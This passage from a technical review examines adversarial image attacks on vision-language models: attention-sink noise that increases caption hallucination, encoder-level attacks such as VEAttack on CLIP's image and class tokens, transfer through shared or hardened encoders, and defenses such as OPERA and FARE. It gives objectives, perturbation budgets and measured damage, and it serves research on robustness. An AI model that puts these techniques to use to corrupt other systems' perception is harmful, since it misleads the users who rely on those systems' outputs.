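More recently, in *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch to change a different target, the 32 final tokens from which a robot model called FastWAM reads its actions. The patch transferred better to another model, LaWAM, where it reduced success from 99% to 41.75%, while the patch method of Lu and colleagues left it at 81%. The objective targets an aggregation point but does not include attention. Part of the effect comes from placement, since Liu and colleagues put the patch under the object the robot has to handle and found this more disruptive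 than other spots on the table.

### Vision-language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Attention-Fool's loss on a vision-language model that answers questions. The nearest work is *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), which covers LLaVA-1.5 and other models. "Hard-label" means that the attacker sees only the model's final output and so cannot compute an attention loss. The researchers measured sensitivity by masking each cell of a 7 by 7 grid and recording how much the answer changed. The sensitive regions differed between models, which makes it harder to design a patch that works on an unknown model.

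Language models already have attention sinks, and a patch would have to compete with them. Suppose that an existing sink holds 90% of a query's attention and the other 196 tokens share the rest equally, each with a score of 0. A captured token would then need a score of about 7.6 to take half the attention, instead of the 5.3 calculated earlier. That makes the attack harder, but not prohibitively so. The attacker could also target the vision encoder, where every image token can attend to the patch. Many of these encoders are versions of CLIP, which has its own class token that other attacks target directly.

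## Forcing attention sinks in image captions

The patches described so far draw attention to one place in the picture. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead added faint noise to the whole image to turn one token of the model's caption, often a comma or full stop, into an attention sink. They expected the rest of the caption to contain more hallucinations, meaning objects, attributes or relations that the image doesn't show. The attack increased hallucination modestly. It is doubtful that the sink caused the increase, and some of the best evidence against it comes from the paper's own experiments.

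### Why captions drift from the image

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) linked sinks to hallucination in *OPERA*. When they plotted the attention between the tokens of generated captions, they saw columns where one token, often a full stop or quotation mark, drew strong attention from all the tokens after it. Hallucinated content often began within ten tokens of such a column. They suggested that the model gathers information from the image and the text so far into this token. Because one token can't hold a whole image, the model then relies more on which words usually occur together, so after mentioning a road it may add cars that aren't in the image. When they split captions of 5,000 photographs at these tokens, the later pieces contained more hallucinated objects.

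Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to training data. Many vision-language models learn from captions written by GPT-4 or GPT-4V. These captions describe the picture first and then turn to its atmosphere, trivial details or loose associations. CLIPScore, which measures how well a sentence matches an image, drops after the first few sentences in both the training captions and the models' own captions. Sinks tend to appear where the score drops. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of them are tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation marks and articles. The sinks' hidden states are also closer to the average hidden state of the input than other generated tokens' are. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that sinks hold a partial and misleading summary of the image and the question.

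Much of this could happen even if sinks had no effect. In one set of tests, LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 90 words in five sentences. If every full stop were a sink, about half of all words would fall within ten tokens of a sink by chance. The later parts of a caption may also be less accurate because the model has already described the obvious objects.

A similar doubt applies to the resemblance to the average input. That average includes the text's first token, so massive activations shared by that token and the sinks could make any sink resemble the average, whatever information the sink had gathered. Repeating the comparison without the dimensions that hold these extreme values would show whether they explain the resemblance.

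According to Su and colleagues, sinks typically emerge during pre-training, and text-only language models also have them on full stops and line breaks. The training captions therefore can't explain why sinks exist, but they could influence where in a reply the sinks appear.

### The objective

The attacker first lets the model write a caption for the image and then looks for the token most likely to become a sink. Let h_i be the hidden state of token i in a chosen layer, and h̄ the mean hidden state of all the image and prompt tokens. The target is the generated token k that points most nearly in the same direction as this mean:

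$$k=\arg\max_{i\,\in\,\text{reply}}\cos(h_i,\bar h)$$

The attention loss pushes the later tokens to attend to k. It is a cross-entropy that treats k as the right answer for each of the n tokens from k onwards. Written out in terms of the attention weights α_jk, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ge k}\log\alpha_{jk}$$

The embedding loss raises the target's similarity to the input, but only up to a threshold σ:

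$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}=\max\big(0,\;\sigma-\cos(h_k,\bar h)\big)$$

Beyond the threshold this loss is zero. Wang and colleagues included the threshold because they wanted the token to hold an incomplete summary of the input, not a faithful one. The attacker then searches for the noise δ that minimises both losses within the perturbation budget, with λ setting the balance between them:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

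The noise can affect the target token because the image tokens come before the reply. Changing the noise also changes the caption, so the attacker has to choose k again after every step. In one example on LLaVA-1.5, the target changed from "items" to "is", then to "hand", then to a full stop.

Like Patch-Fool, this attack works on attention weights after softmax, but taking the logarithm keeps the gradient from starting near zero. The slope of −log α with respect to the token's own score before softmax is −(1 − α), which is close to −1 when the token has almost no attention.

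Neither loss measures the caption's content, so an image whose caption had a strong sink and no mistakes would satisfy the objective completely. Any hallucination must therefore result from the sink or be a side effect of the noise, and the experiments have to show which.

### Results on four open models

Wang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, open models from 2023. They used GPT-4 to compare each caption sentence with human annotations of the picture and mark the hallucinated parts. The adversarial noise changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, 5/255 or 8/255. They generated captions with three decoding methods: greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token; beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the best; and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more likely tokens. The only baseline was random noise of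 the same magnitude.

| Model | Beam search | Greedy | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 64.9 / 70.2 / 70.8 | 77.3 / 77.2 / 78.4 | 51.6 / 51.4 / 58.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.7 / 73.1 / 75.7 | 48.1 / 48.6 / 55.8 | 49.9 / 53.2 / 57.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.8 / 65.9 / 68.0 | 56.0 / 58.8 / 61.1 | 56.1 / 57.0 / 62.9 |
| Shikra | 53.2 / 54.8 / 59.1 | 48.6 / 50.3 / 59.0 | 50.7 / 49.7 / 59.4 |

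*Hallucinated words (%) for clean images / the most damaging random noise / the most damaging attack, from Wang and colleagues.*

The attack's optimised noise clearly causes more hallucination than random noise. At its best, the attack produces a higher share of hallucinated words in all twelve comparisons, by 0.6 to 9.7 points. The smallest gap is for InstructBLIP with beam search, which hallucinated 70.8% of its words under the attack and 70.2% under random noise, both at a budget of 5/255. Averaged over all budgets, the attack raised that share by 4.3 points, while random noise lowered it by 0.2.

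But the effect is small for an attacker who has the model's weights. With beam search, the models already hallucinated between 53% and 72% of their words on clean images. Switching LLaVA-1.5 from greedy decoding to beam search raised its hallucination rate by almost 24 points, about three times the attack's largest increase on that model. The measurements are also unstable enough that a rise of a few points in a single test is weak evidence of an effect. Individual tests with random noise ranged from 3.8 points below the clean rate to 5.3 above it.

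A higher share of hallucinated words doesn't always mean more false content either. Under beam search at 5/255, LLaVA-1.5's captions shrank from 116 to 108 words, and the number of hallucinated words fell from 79 to 75. The share rose because the number of accurate words fell by a larger proportion.

Human experts checked GPT-4's judgments on two of the models and found smaller rises. They measured 5.6 points for LLaVA-1.5, compared with GPT-4's 7.7, and 2.8 points for MiniGPT-4, compared with GPT-4's 3.4. So the effect is real, but GPT-4 probably overstates it somewhat. A user would also struggle to notice it, because the attack didn't generally make captions longer and GPT-4 still rated them as fluent.

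The experiments don't compare the sink attack with a gradient-optimised diffuse attack, such as those on vision encoders, or with the same attack aimed at an ordinary word. A fair comparison needs both controls. Without them, the results show that optimised noise works better than random noise, but not that aiming at a sink helps.

*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) tested a more direct attack, which optimised the image to make a model give a chosen answer. With a budget of 4/255, at least 98.97% of the attacks made the model deny the presence of an object that was in the picture. The test covered four models and 518 images from POPE, a benchmark that asks yes-or-no questions about objects. Forcing one wrong word is much easier than spoiling a whole caption, so the percentages aren't comparable. Still, a white-box attacker can do a lot with such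 a small budget, and the sink objective seems to achieve only a little of what is possible.

### Transfer through a shared encoder

In a transfer attack, images made on LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's share of hallucinated words from 53.2% to 65.9%. This 12.7-point rise was larger than any in the white-box tests on models without added defenses, where the largest was 10.4 points.

This is odd if the attack depends on the particular sinks in a model's replies, because then it should work best on the model whose attention the attacker optimised. A likely explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra use the same vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share another, from the EVA family. Averaging the paper's figures over the three decoding methods shows how much this matters:

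| Model that reads the image | Average rise in hallucinated words (points) |
|---|---|
| The model used to make it | 6.3 |
| The other model with the same encoder | 7.3 |
| Models with a different encoder | 3.6 |

*Averages calculated from the caption results of Wang and colleagues.*

Wang and colleagues also noticed that the attack transferred better between models with the same encoder. They attributed this to similar hidden states and to the disturbed attention. A simpler account is that the noise corrupts the encoder's output, so any language model that receives it describes a slightly wrong picture. If so, the Shikra result is little evidence of whether the attack would transfer to an unfamiliar model.

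The sink could still play a role. All four language models belong to the LLaMA family, so they may well form sinks in similar places. The average rise of 3.6 points on models with a different encoder was also larger than the rise from random noise. But the sink hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why the encoder matters so much.

The attack also raised the share of hallucinated words by 3.4 points on GPT-4o mini and 5.3 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small commercial models from 2024. Random noise alone sometimes had effects this large on the open models. Human raters found that the two commercial models more often got attributes and relations wrong, while the open models tended to invent things. Both commercial models are now several generations old, so we can infer almost nothing from these results about commercial models in late 2026.

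### OPERA and other defenses under attack

OPERA, the method that Huang and colleagues built on their observation, should be well placed to stop this attack, since it penalises the very pattern that the attack creates. It works during beam search, where several candidate texts compete. For each candidate it takes the attention among the most recent generated tokens, multiplies every weight by a constant c, and then multiplies the results down each column:

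$$\phi=\max_{j}\prod_{i=j}^{t-1}c\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here t is the position of the next token. The constant is 50 in the experiments, so attention weights above 2% raise the score and weights below 2% lower it. A token that receives 4% of the attention from each of ten tokens scores 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, while one that receives 1% scores about 0.001. OPERA subtracts a multiple of φ from the candidate's scores, which favours texts without a strong column. If the same column keeps dominating, OPERA goes back to the token that formed it and chooses a different continuation.

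OPERA's benefit on clean images varied by model. Huang and colleagues measured it with CHAIR, which checks a caption against a list of objects in the photograph. Switching from ordinary beam search to OPERA lowered the sentence-level score from 50.4 to 36.2 on Shikra, but only from 48.8 to 44.6 on LLaVA-1.5. In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Zhang and colleagues re-ran OPERA on LLaVA-1.5 and found a similar drop, from 51.0 to 47.0. Average caption length also fell, from 102 to 95. Some of the gain may come from the shorter captions, which have fewer chances to include a wrong object.

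Wang and colleagues tested the attack against OPERA and four other defenses. VCD offsets the model's language biases by comparing its predictions for the original image and a distorted version. "Less is more" retrains the model to end its replies sooner, and LRV-Instruction retrains it on examples that include false premises. LURE uses a second model to correct the finished caption.

| Model and defense | Clean images | Worst attack |
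|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, beam search, no defense | 71.7 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 51.9 | 58.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Less is more" | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, beam search, no defense | 62.8 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 70.8 | 75.5 |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 53.5 | 67.9 |

*Hallucinated words (%), from Wang and colleagues.*

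OPERA does not protect MiniGPT-4. The attack raises the share of hallucinated words from 45.8% to 63.8%, slightly above the undefended model's rate on clean images. But OPERA keeps most of its benefit on LLaVA-1.5, because the model hallucinates 58.2% of its words under attack, compared with 71.7% for ordinary beam search on clean images. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say the attack breaks every defense and restores the undefended level. LRV-Instruction is a poor test because MiniGPT-4 hallucinated more with it than without it even on clean images.

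It is unclear why OPERA does so badly on MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that it can handle natural sinks but not adversarial ones. One weakness in its design is that the penalty helps only if some candidates have weaker columns than others. If the image pushes every candidate towards the same sink, OPERA can only go back and rewrite, and it limits how often it does so. Another possibility is that the noise has already damaged the image tokens. OPERA uses only the attention between generated tokens, so removing a sink from the caption wouldn't repair that damage.

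### Errors that come before any sink

A simpler defense helps distinguish between these explanations. It monitors attention during generation and ends the reply just before a sink would appear. Wang and colleagues tried this on two models with greedy decoding.

| | Words | Hallucinated words (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, full caption, clean image | 102.9 | 77.3 | 8.58 |
| InstructBLIP, stopped early, clean image | 46.5 | 52.6 | 5.55 |
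| InstructBLIP, stopped early, attack at 8/255 | 46.3 | 70.0 | 5.28 |
| MiniGPT-4, full caption, clean image | 79.7 | 56.0 | 8.81 |
| MiniGPT-4, stopped early, clean image | 51.1 | 53.7 | 6.39 |
| MiniGPT-4, stopped early, attack at 8/255 | 51.9 | 59.9 | 5.69 |

*From Wang and colleagues.*

This damages replies too much to be a practical defense. It shortens them by 45% on average and often leaves them incomplete. The paper reports a 64% loss of quality, but its scores for clean images imply losses of 35% on InstructBLIP and 27% on MiniGPT-4, so 64% is closer to the share of quality that remained.

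The shortened captions of attacked images should contain no sink, yet the attack still raised their share of hallucinated words by up to 17.4 points on InstructBLIP and 6.2 on MiniGPT-4. With the same decoding, it raised the share in InstructBLIP's full captions by at most 1.1 points. If the hallucinations came from the sink, cutting the caption before it should have removed most of the attack's effect, but the effect on InstructBLIP grew.

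The detector may have missed some sinks, since it can identify one only after several later tokens have attended to it. Missed sinks could explain part of the remaining effect, but they are unlikely to explain an effect many times larger than the one on full captions.

Stopping captions early reduced the hallucination rate on clean images by 25 points for InstructBLIP but only 2 for MiniGPT-4. This doesn't show that natural sinks cause hallucinations either, because later sentences tend to be less accurate and any cut would probably help to some degree. A proper test would compare these captions with clean captions cut to the same length without regard to sinks.

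One of the paper's own examples shows the same thing. LLaVA-1.5 captions a photograph of a man eating cereal. By the end of the optimisation, the target is a full stop, and the caption begins with "a woman sitting at a dining table". The word "woman" comes before any punctuation mark, and the attention mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the full stop cannot have caused this mistake.

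The white-box attack also reduced accuracy on short answers. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require general knowledge, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 52.3% and Shikra's from 55.3% to 51.3%. An answer of a few words leaves little room for a sink to form and for later text to drift. Huang and colleagues used this argument to explain why OPERA barely helped on POPE's short answers, where it raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 84.9 to 85.4.

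The early mistakes, the short answers and the role of the shared encoder together suggest that the noise mainly changes what the model perceives. The new sink may add some hallucination later in the caption, but these experiments don't show how much.

### Do sinks cause hallucination at all?

The attack relies on the common belief that attention sinks contribute to hallucination. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that earlier work "widely presumes" that weakening sinks reduces hallucination. *KVSmooth* (2026) describes a strong correlation between sinks and hallucinations, but adds that existing studies don't explain why one should trigger the other. *SAGE* (2026) similarly reports that errors often occur within five tokens after a sink. Such counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often errors follow ordinary punctuation.

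The correlation does seem to be useful for detection. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier to recognise hallucinations in text-only models from the attention that sinks receive. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, the ones that pass information on to other tokens. This fits the idea that some sinks carry harmful content, but it fits equally well with the idea that a model lacking the relevant information both attends more to sinks and makes mistakes.

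Interventions are more informative than correlations, and those on image tokens have mostly found little effect. When *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) added explicit masking of image sinks to its method for reducing hallucination, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell only from 45.63% to 45.58%. But the method already avoids attention heads that sinks dominate, so masking may have had little left to remove. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) found that removing the two to ten tokens with the most attention helped, while removing more than ten did harm. Selecting tokens by attention alone can also remove important parts of the image, so neither the benefit nor the harm can be attributed purely to sinks.

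Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, on ten recent models, in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. Editing the key along that direction removed the sink without changing the token's value vector. In the four models with strong image sinks and ordinary full attention, removing the sinks changed accuracy by at most three points. The freed attention went back to the text sink instead of spreading over the image. Before the edit, the sinks had received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

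Zhang and colleagues also forced the freed attention onto the image, which increased attention to the object in question by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still didn't change. This counts against the common explanation that sinks cause mistakes by drawing attention away from the image, at least for questions about fine detail. The edit did change the output of the Gemma-4 models, in which most layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. When the text sink is out of reach, some image tokens with value vectors of normal size take over its role. An attack on sinks might therefore have more effect on these models.

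These studies edited sinks in the image rather than punctuation in a caption, so they don't directly refute Huang or Wang and colleagues. A direct test would keep a caption's words fixed, suppress attention to one full stop, and measure whether the next false object becomes less likely. OPERA comes closest, but it also changes which words the model writes.

Late drift may have other causes. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) focuses on the growing context of the reply, and lists earlier work on language habits, objects that often occur together, uncertainty and position in the text. Any of these could produce more false content late in a caption, with or without a sink.

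No one seems to have published an independent replication of the attack since Wang and colleagues presented it at USENIX Security in August 2025. The nearest later work is *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which also redirects attention but specifies the reply the model should give. It caused more hallucination on POPE than the attacks it was compared with, carried over better to new questions, and could make replies much longer. Because its objective includes a chosen output, its success doesn't show that a sink alone would be enough.

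Running the attack on a model without strong sinks would be a good test of the mechanism. Su and colleagues describe a candidate, LongCat-Flash, whose developers added losses during pre-training to suppress sinks and massive activations. If no sink formed but hallucinations still rose as much as in LLaVA-1.5, the altered image tokens would have to be the cause.

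## The class token against the image tokens in a shared vision encoder

If adversarial noise works by corrupting the vision encoder's output, an attacker can ignore the language model and attack the encoder alone. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this, and compares attacks on the class token, which summarises the image, with attacks on the image tokens in the same encoder. Attacking the image tokens did far more damage to LLaVA-1.5. This is the most direct published test of a summary token against a target spread across many tokens, but LLaVA-1.5 never uses the class token, and most of the difference disappears in models that can use it.

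### One encoder in many models

Most large vision-language models take their encoder from CLIP, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). CLIP learned to match images with captions by comparing the class token's final vector with a vector for the text. LLaVA passes only the image tokens to its projector, so the language model does not directly receive the class token's summary of the image.

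Anyone can download CLIP's weights, so an attacker who knows that a product contains CLIP has white-box access to the encoder and no access to the rest. Researchers call this a gray-box setting. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used the CLIP and EVA-CLIP encoders in this way to attack LLaVA, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced VT-Attack, which targets the encoded image tokens. It pushes each image token away from its original value and from the centre of its cluster of similar tokens, and it pushes the class token away from the image's caption.

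VEAttack is simpler. It looks for noise δ that turns every image token away from its original direction. With z_j(x) for the encoder's output at image token j, and n for the number of image tokens, the objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(z_j(x+\delta),\,z_j(x)\big)$$

The class-token version uses the cosine similarity for the class token alone instead of the average over the image tokens. Both versions change every pixel slightly, and neither needs a label, a question or the language model. The two attacks therefore have the same perturbation budget and attacker access, and differ only in which tokens they target.

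### The bound of 3/√n

Mei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the class token to be the weaker target. Suppose that one attack disturbs the class token and another disturbs the image tokens, both by the same amount. Their Proposition 2 states that the first attack's effect on the projector's output, relative to the second's, is at most

$$\frac{3+\epsilon_V}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where ε_V is a small correction. CLIP's 224-pixel version produces 256 image tokens, so the bound is 3/16, or about 0.19.

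The derivation uses a single attention layer in which every token spreads its attention almost evenly, giving each other token a weight of about 1/n. Let σ be the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. The attacker disturbs the class token's output by an amount D, follows the gradient back to the layer's inputs, and then runs the layer forward again. Most of the change falls on the class token's own input, and each image token's input changes by at most σD/n. On the way forward, each image token's output changes for three reasons. It reads the altered class token (up to σD/n), it reads all the other altered image tokens (up to σ²D/n in total), and it keeps its own alteration (up to σD/n). Adding these and combining the n tokens into one Euclidean length gives

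$$\frac{\|\Delta z_{\text{image}}\|}{\|\Delta z_{\text{class}}\|}\le\frac{2\sigma+\sigma^{2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The 3 in the numerator comes from setting σ to 1. Mei and colleagues measured a σ of 1.23 in the encoder's last layer, which makes the numerator almost 4 and the bound about 0.25.

The main problems with the proof are its assumptions. The attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, not hidden states, so noise of 4/255 need not disturb the class token and the image tokens equally. The assumption that attention is spread evenly is also doubtful in large encoders, which concentrate information in a few high-norm tokens. If the class token gave half its attention to one image token, that token could keep a change of about 0.5D, more than the bound allows for the whole image. The last step of the proof also divides one lower bound by another, which does not limit the ratio, because the projector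 stretches some directions more than others.

The most serious problem is the change to the class token's own input, which in the encoder's first layer is a fixed learned vector that no pixel can affect. If only the image tokens' inputs can change and attention is even, the class token receives their average multiplied by the value matrix. To move the class token by D, an attacker must then shift that average by at least D/σ. Across 256 image tokens, that is a total change of at least 16D/σ, or 13D with the measured σ. A real encoder has many layers and probably lies between the two extremes, so the proposition can't predict how much weaker the class-token attack will be.

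At equal pixel budgets, the class-token attack changed the image tokens and the projector's output much less than the image-token attack did, which supports the direction of the claim. But an attack should change the quantity it optimises more than an attack that doesn't optimise it, so damage to the model's answers is the better test.

### The two targets compared

Mei and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen images per dataset with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people.

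| Target | Captions (COCO) | Questions (VQAv2) | Object presence (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 43.6 / 25.5 | 56.0 / 50.0 | 69.4 / 59.1 |
| Class token and image tokens | 22.0 / 10.5 | 46.4 / 42.0 | 59.2 / 46.0 |
| Image tokens | 10.8 / 7.1 | 42.9 / 38.4 | 47.5 / 42.8 |

*Scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B at budgets of 2/255 / 4/255, from Mei and colleagues. Lower means a stronger attack.*

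On all three tasks, the image-token attack does more damage at 2/255 than the class-token attack does at 4/255, twice the perturbation.

Adding the class token to the objective also weakened the attack, presumably because the two goals compete for a small perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues found that it helped slightly on five of the seven models they could test, but they allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and ten times as many optimisation steps.

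The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures distance. When Mei and colleagues replaced the cosine with Euclidean distance, the image-token attack at 4/255 left a caption score of 39.6 instead of 7.1. A Euclidean attack on the class token left 25.2, apparently at the same budget, so the class token was the better target with this measure. They suggest that Euclidean distance concentrates the change in a few dimensions. It could also concentrate the change in a few high-norm tokens, because a sum of Euclidean distances gives most weight to tokens with long vectors, whereas the cosine weights every token equally. LLaVA-1.5 seems able to do without those high-norm tokens.

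How well an attack on the class token works also depends on the question. Wang and colleagues judged by hand the answers of Otter, another model with a CLIP encoder. Attacking the class token spoiled 86.0% of captions, and attacking the image tokens spoiled 88.4%. On simple questions, such as whether there is a pen in the picture, attacking the class token spoiled only 31.5% of answers, compared with 69.8% for the image tokens. This fits the class token's role as a summary, because an attack on it changes the gist of the image but leaves much of the local detail intact.

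### The 94.5% and 75.7% drops

The paper's headline figures are averages over two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo-9B, at 4/255. Captions of COCO photographs lost 94.5% of their score, compared with 79.8% under AttackVLM-ii, an earlier attack on the class token. The 75.7% drop in question answering comes from TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture; the class-token attack caused a 66.4% drop. On VQAv2, where the questions are more general, the drops were only 45.2% and 32.0%.

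Mei and colleagues attribute the smaller drops in question answering to models attending more to the instruction and slightly less to the image when answering questions than when writing captions. Guessing probably also contributes, since many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers.

OpenFlamingo is a partial exception. The image-token attack degraded its captions much more, but at 4/255 the class-token attack lowered its POPE score further, to 48.1 compared with 59.6 under the image-token attack.

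The eightfold time saving is for a version of VEAttack with half the steps and a budget of 8/255, relative to a white-box attack that runs the whole model. With the full number of steps and a budget of 4/255, VEAttack took 8.5 hours on COCO and the white-box attack took 41.9, about a fivefold saving. The white-box attack still did more damage, reducing the caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero, while the faster VEAttack reduced them to 5.5 and 9.4%. The saving comes from skipping the language model, so an attack on the class token would save just as much time.

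Because VEAttack skips the language model, it also works across tasks. When a white-box attack optimised images for VQAv2 questions, LLaVA-1.5 still scored 58.5 on captioning. VEAttack, which optimises for neither task, reduced the captioning score to 7.1. The white-box attack was better at its own task, reducing VQAv2 accuracy to 25.3%, compared with 38.4% for VEAttack.

### Hardened encoders and the "Möbius band"

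Defenders can also focus on the shared encoder. In adversarial fine-tuning, they train CLIP's encoder further on attacked images, then put it back into an existing model without retraining the language model.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. TeCoA is supervised: it trains the encoder to match an attacked image with the text for its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". This tends to overfit to the classes in the training data. FARE needs no labels and instead keeps the output for an attacked image close to what the original encoder gave for the clean one:

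$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|F_\theta(x+\delta)-F_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here F_θ is the encoder being trained and F_orig is a frozen copy of the original. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a FARE-like loss with full captions, pulling each attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. They report better robustness than earlier methods on classification, captioning and question answering.

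Mei and colleagues tested VEAttack on encoders that TeCoA and FARE had hardened against noise of 4/255. They also used the hardened encoders to make adversarial images for other models.

| Encoder used to make the attack | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
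| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

*Caption scores on COCO, from Mei and colleagues. The budget is 8/255 for the LLaVA models and 16/255 for the other three, which use different encoders.*

Hardening protects LLaVA almost completely from adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP, but images made on a hardened encoder transfer much better. Switching the source from CLIP to the hardened encoder FARE increased the drop from 43% to 91% on MiniGPT-4 and from 5% to 27% on Qwen-VL. Mei and colleagues call this a "Möbius band" because robustness and vulnerability seem to lead into each other.

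Their explanation is that ordinary CLIP responds to faint patterns that don't affect other models, so an attack on it can succeed by exploiting those patterns. A hardened encoder ignores many of them, so noise that fools it has to disturb features that other encoders also use. Their measurements fit this explanation, since noise made on FARE strongly changed ordinary CLIP's image tokens, while noise made on CLIP barely changed FARE's.

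Publishing the weights of a hardened encoder mainly puts other models at risk, because it gives attackers a better tool. A developer who adopts the encoder doesn't make their own model easier to attack, but the model does become less accurate on clean images. Caption scores on those images fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA.

The table also suggests that the direct test overstates FARE's robustness. Attacking FARE's own encoder with VEAttack left LLaVA's score at 48.6, but images made on TeCoA lowered it to 25.1. A transfer attack should not beat a white-box attack on the same model unless the white-box attack missed stronger perturbations. OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern, scoring 36.4 under the direct attack and 22.6 under the transfer attack.

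TeCoA and FARE train on CLIP's overall image embedding, which comes from the class token, so they only indirectly protect the image tokens that LLaVA uses. A version of FARE that keeps the image tokens stable would fit LLaVA better, and comparing it with the original under VEAttack would show how much the choice of token matters for defense. The experiment did not include class-token attacks on hardened encoders, so it is also unknown whether the Möbius effect depends on attacking image tokens.

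Some encoders are poor sources for attacks on other models. Attacks made on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL badly damaged those models but had almost no effect on LLaVA or OpenFlamingo, even at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Attacking one shared encoder becomes less useful as more developers train their own.

(In *PA-Attack* (2026), Mei, Wang and colleagues kept the image tokens as the target but used the class token's attention to decide which of them to weight most. The attack cut scores by 75.1% on average, but it also steers the image towards a dissimilar prototype, so that figure doesn't measure the benefit of the weighting.)

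### When the model reads through learned queries

BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 put a Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors, between the encoder and the language model. The query vectors attend to the encoder's output, and each collects some of its content. In InstructBLIP, the encoder produces 257 vectors, one for the class token and 256 for the image tokens, but the language model receives only the 32 query outputs. These outputs are an aggregation point in the strict sense, because all the image information that reaches the language model passes through them.

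The class token is a better target in these models. On MiniGPT-4 at 8/255, the class-token attack lowered the caption score to 5.4, while VEAttack lowered it to 10.0. Mei and colleagues describe VEAttack as the stronger attack throughout, but it was stronger on only three of the five caption measures, so the two are roughly equal. VT-Attack's component attacks show the same pattern. On LLaVA, the image-token component lowered the match between image and caption by 2.0 points more than the class-token component did. On the three Q-Former models, the difference was between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

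The likely reason is that the Q-Former's queries can attend to the class token, while LLaVA discards it. Removing the class token from the Q-Former's input and repeating both attacks would test this. CLIP's results as a classifier also fit the explanation, because CLIP classifies images using only the class token. An attack on the match between the class token and the correct label cut mean accuracy over twelve datasets from 58.8% to 1.3%, while VEAttack cut it to 7.3%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first attack also used the labels.

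An attacker can also target the queries themselves. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) maximises the squared difference between the query outputs for the clean and attacked images. Because InstructBLIP's Q-Former also takes the question as input, *QAVA* averages this loss over randomly chosen questions unrelated to the image.

| Objective | Questions used for the attack | Score on 50 questions per image |
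|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 78.0 |
| Final answer | The same 50 | 42.4 |
| Final answer | 25 random ones | 54.5 |
| Query outputs | The same 50 | 44.4 |
| Query outputs | 10 random ones | 44.9 |

*InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B on 32 images from VQAv2, at 8/255, from Zhang and colleagues.*

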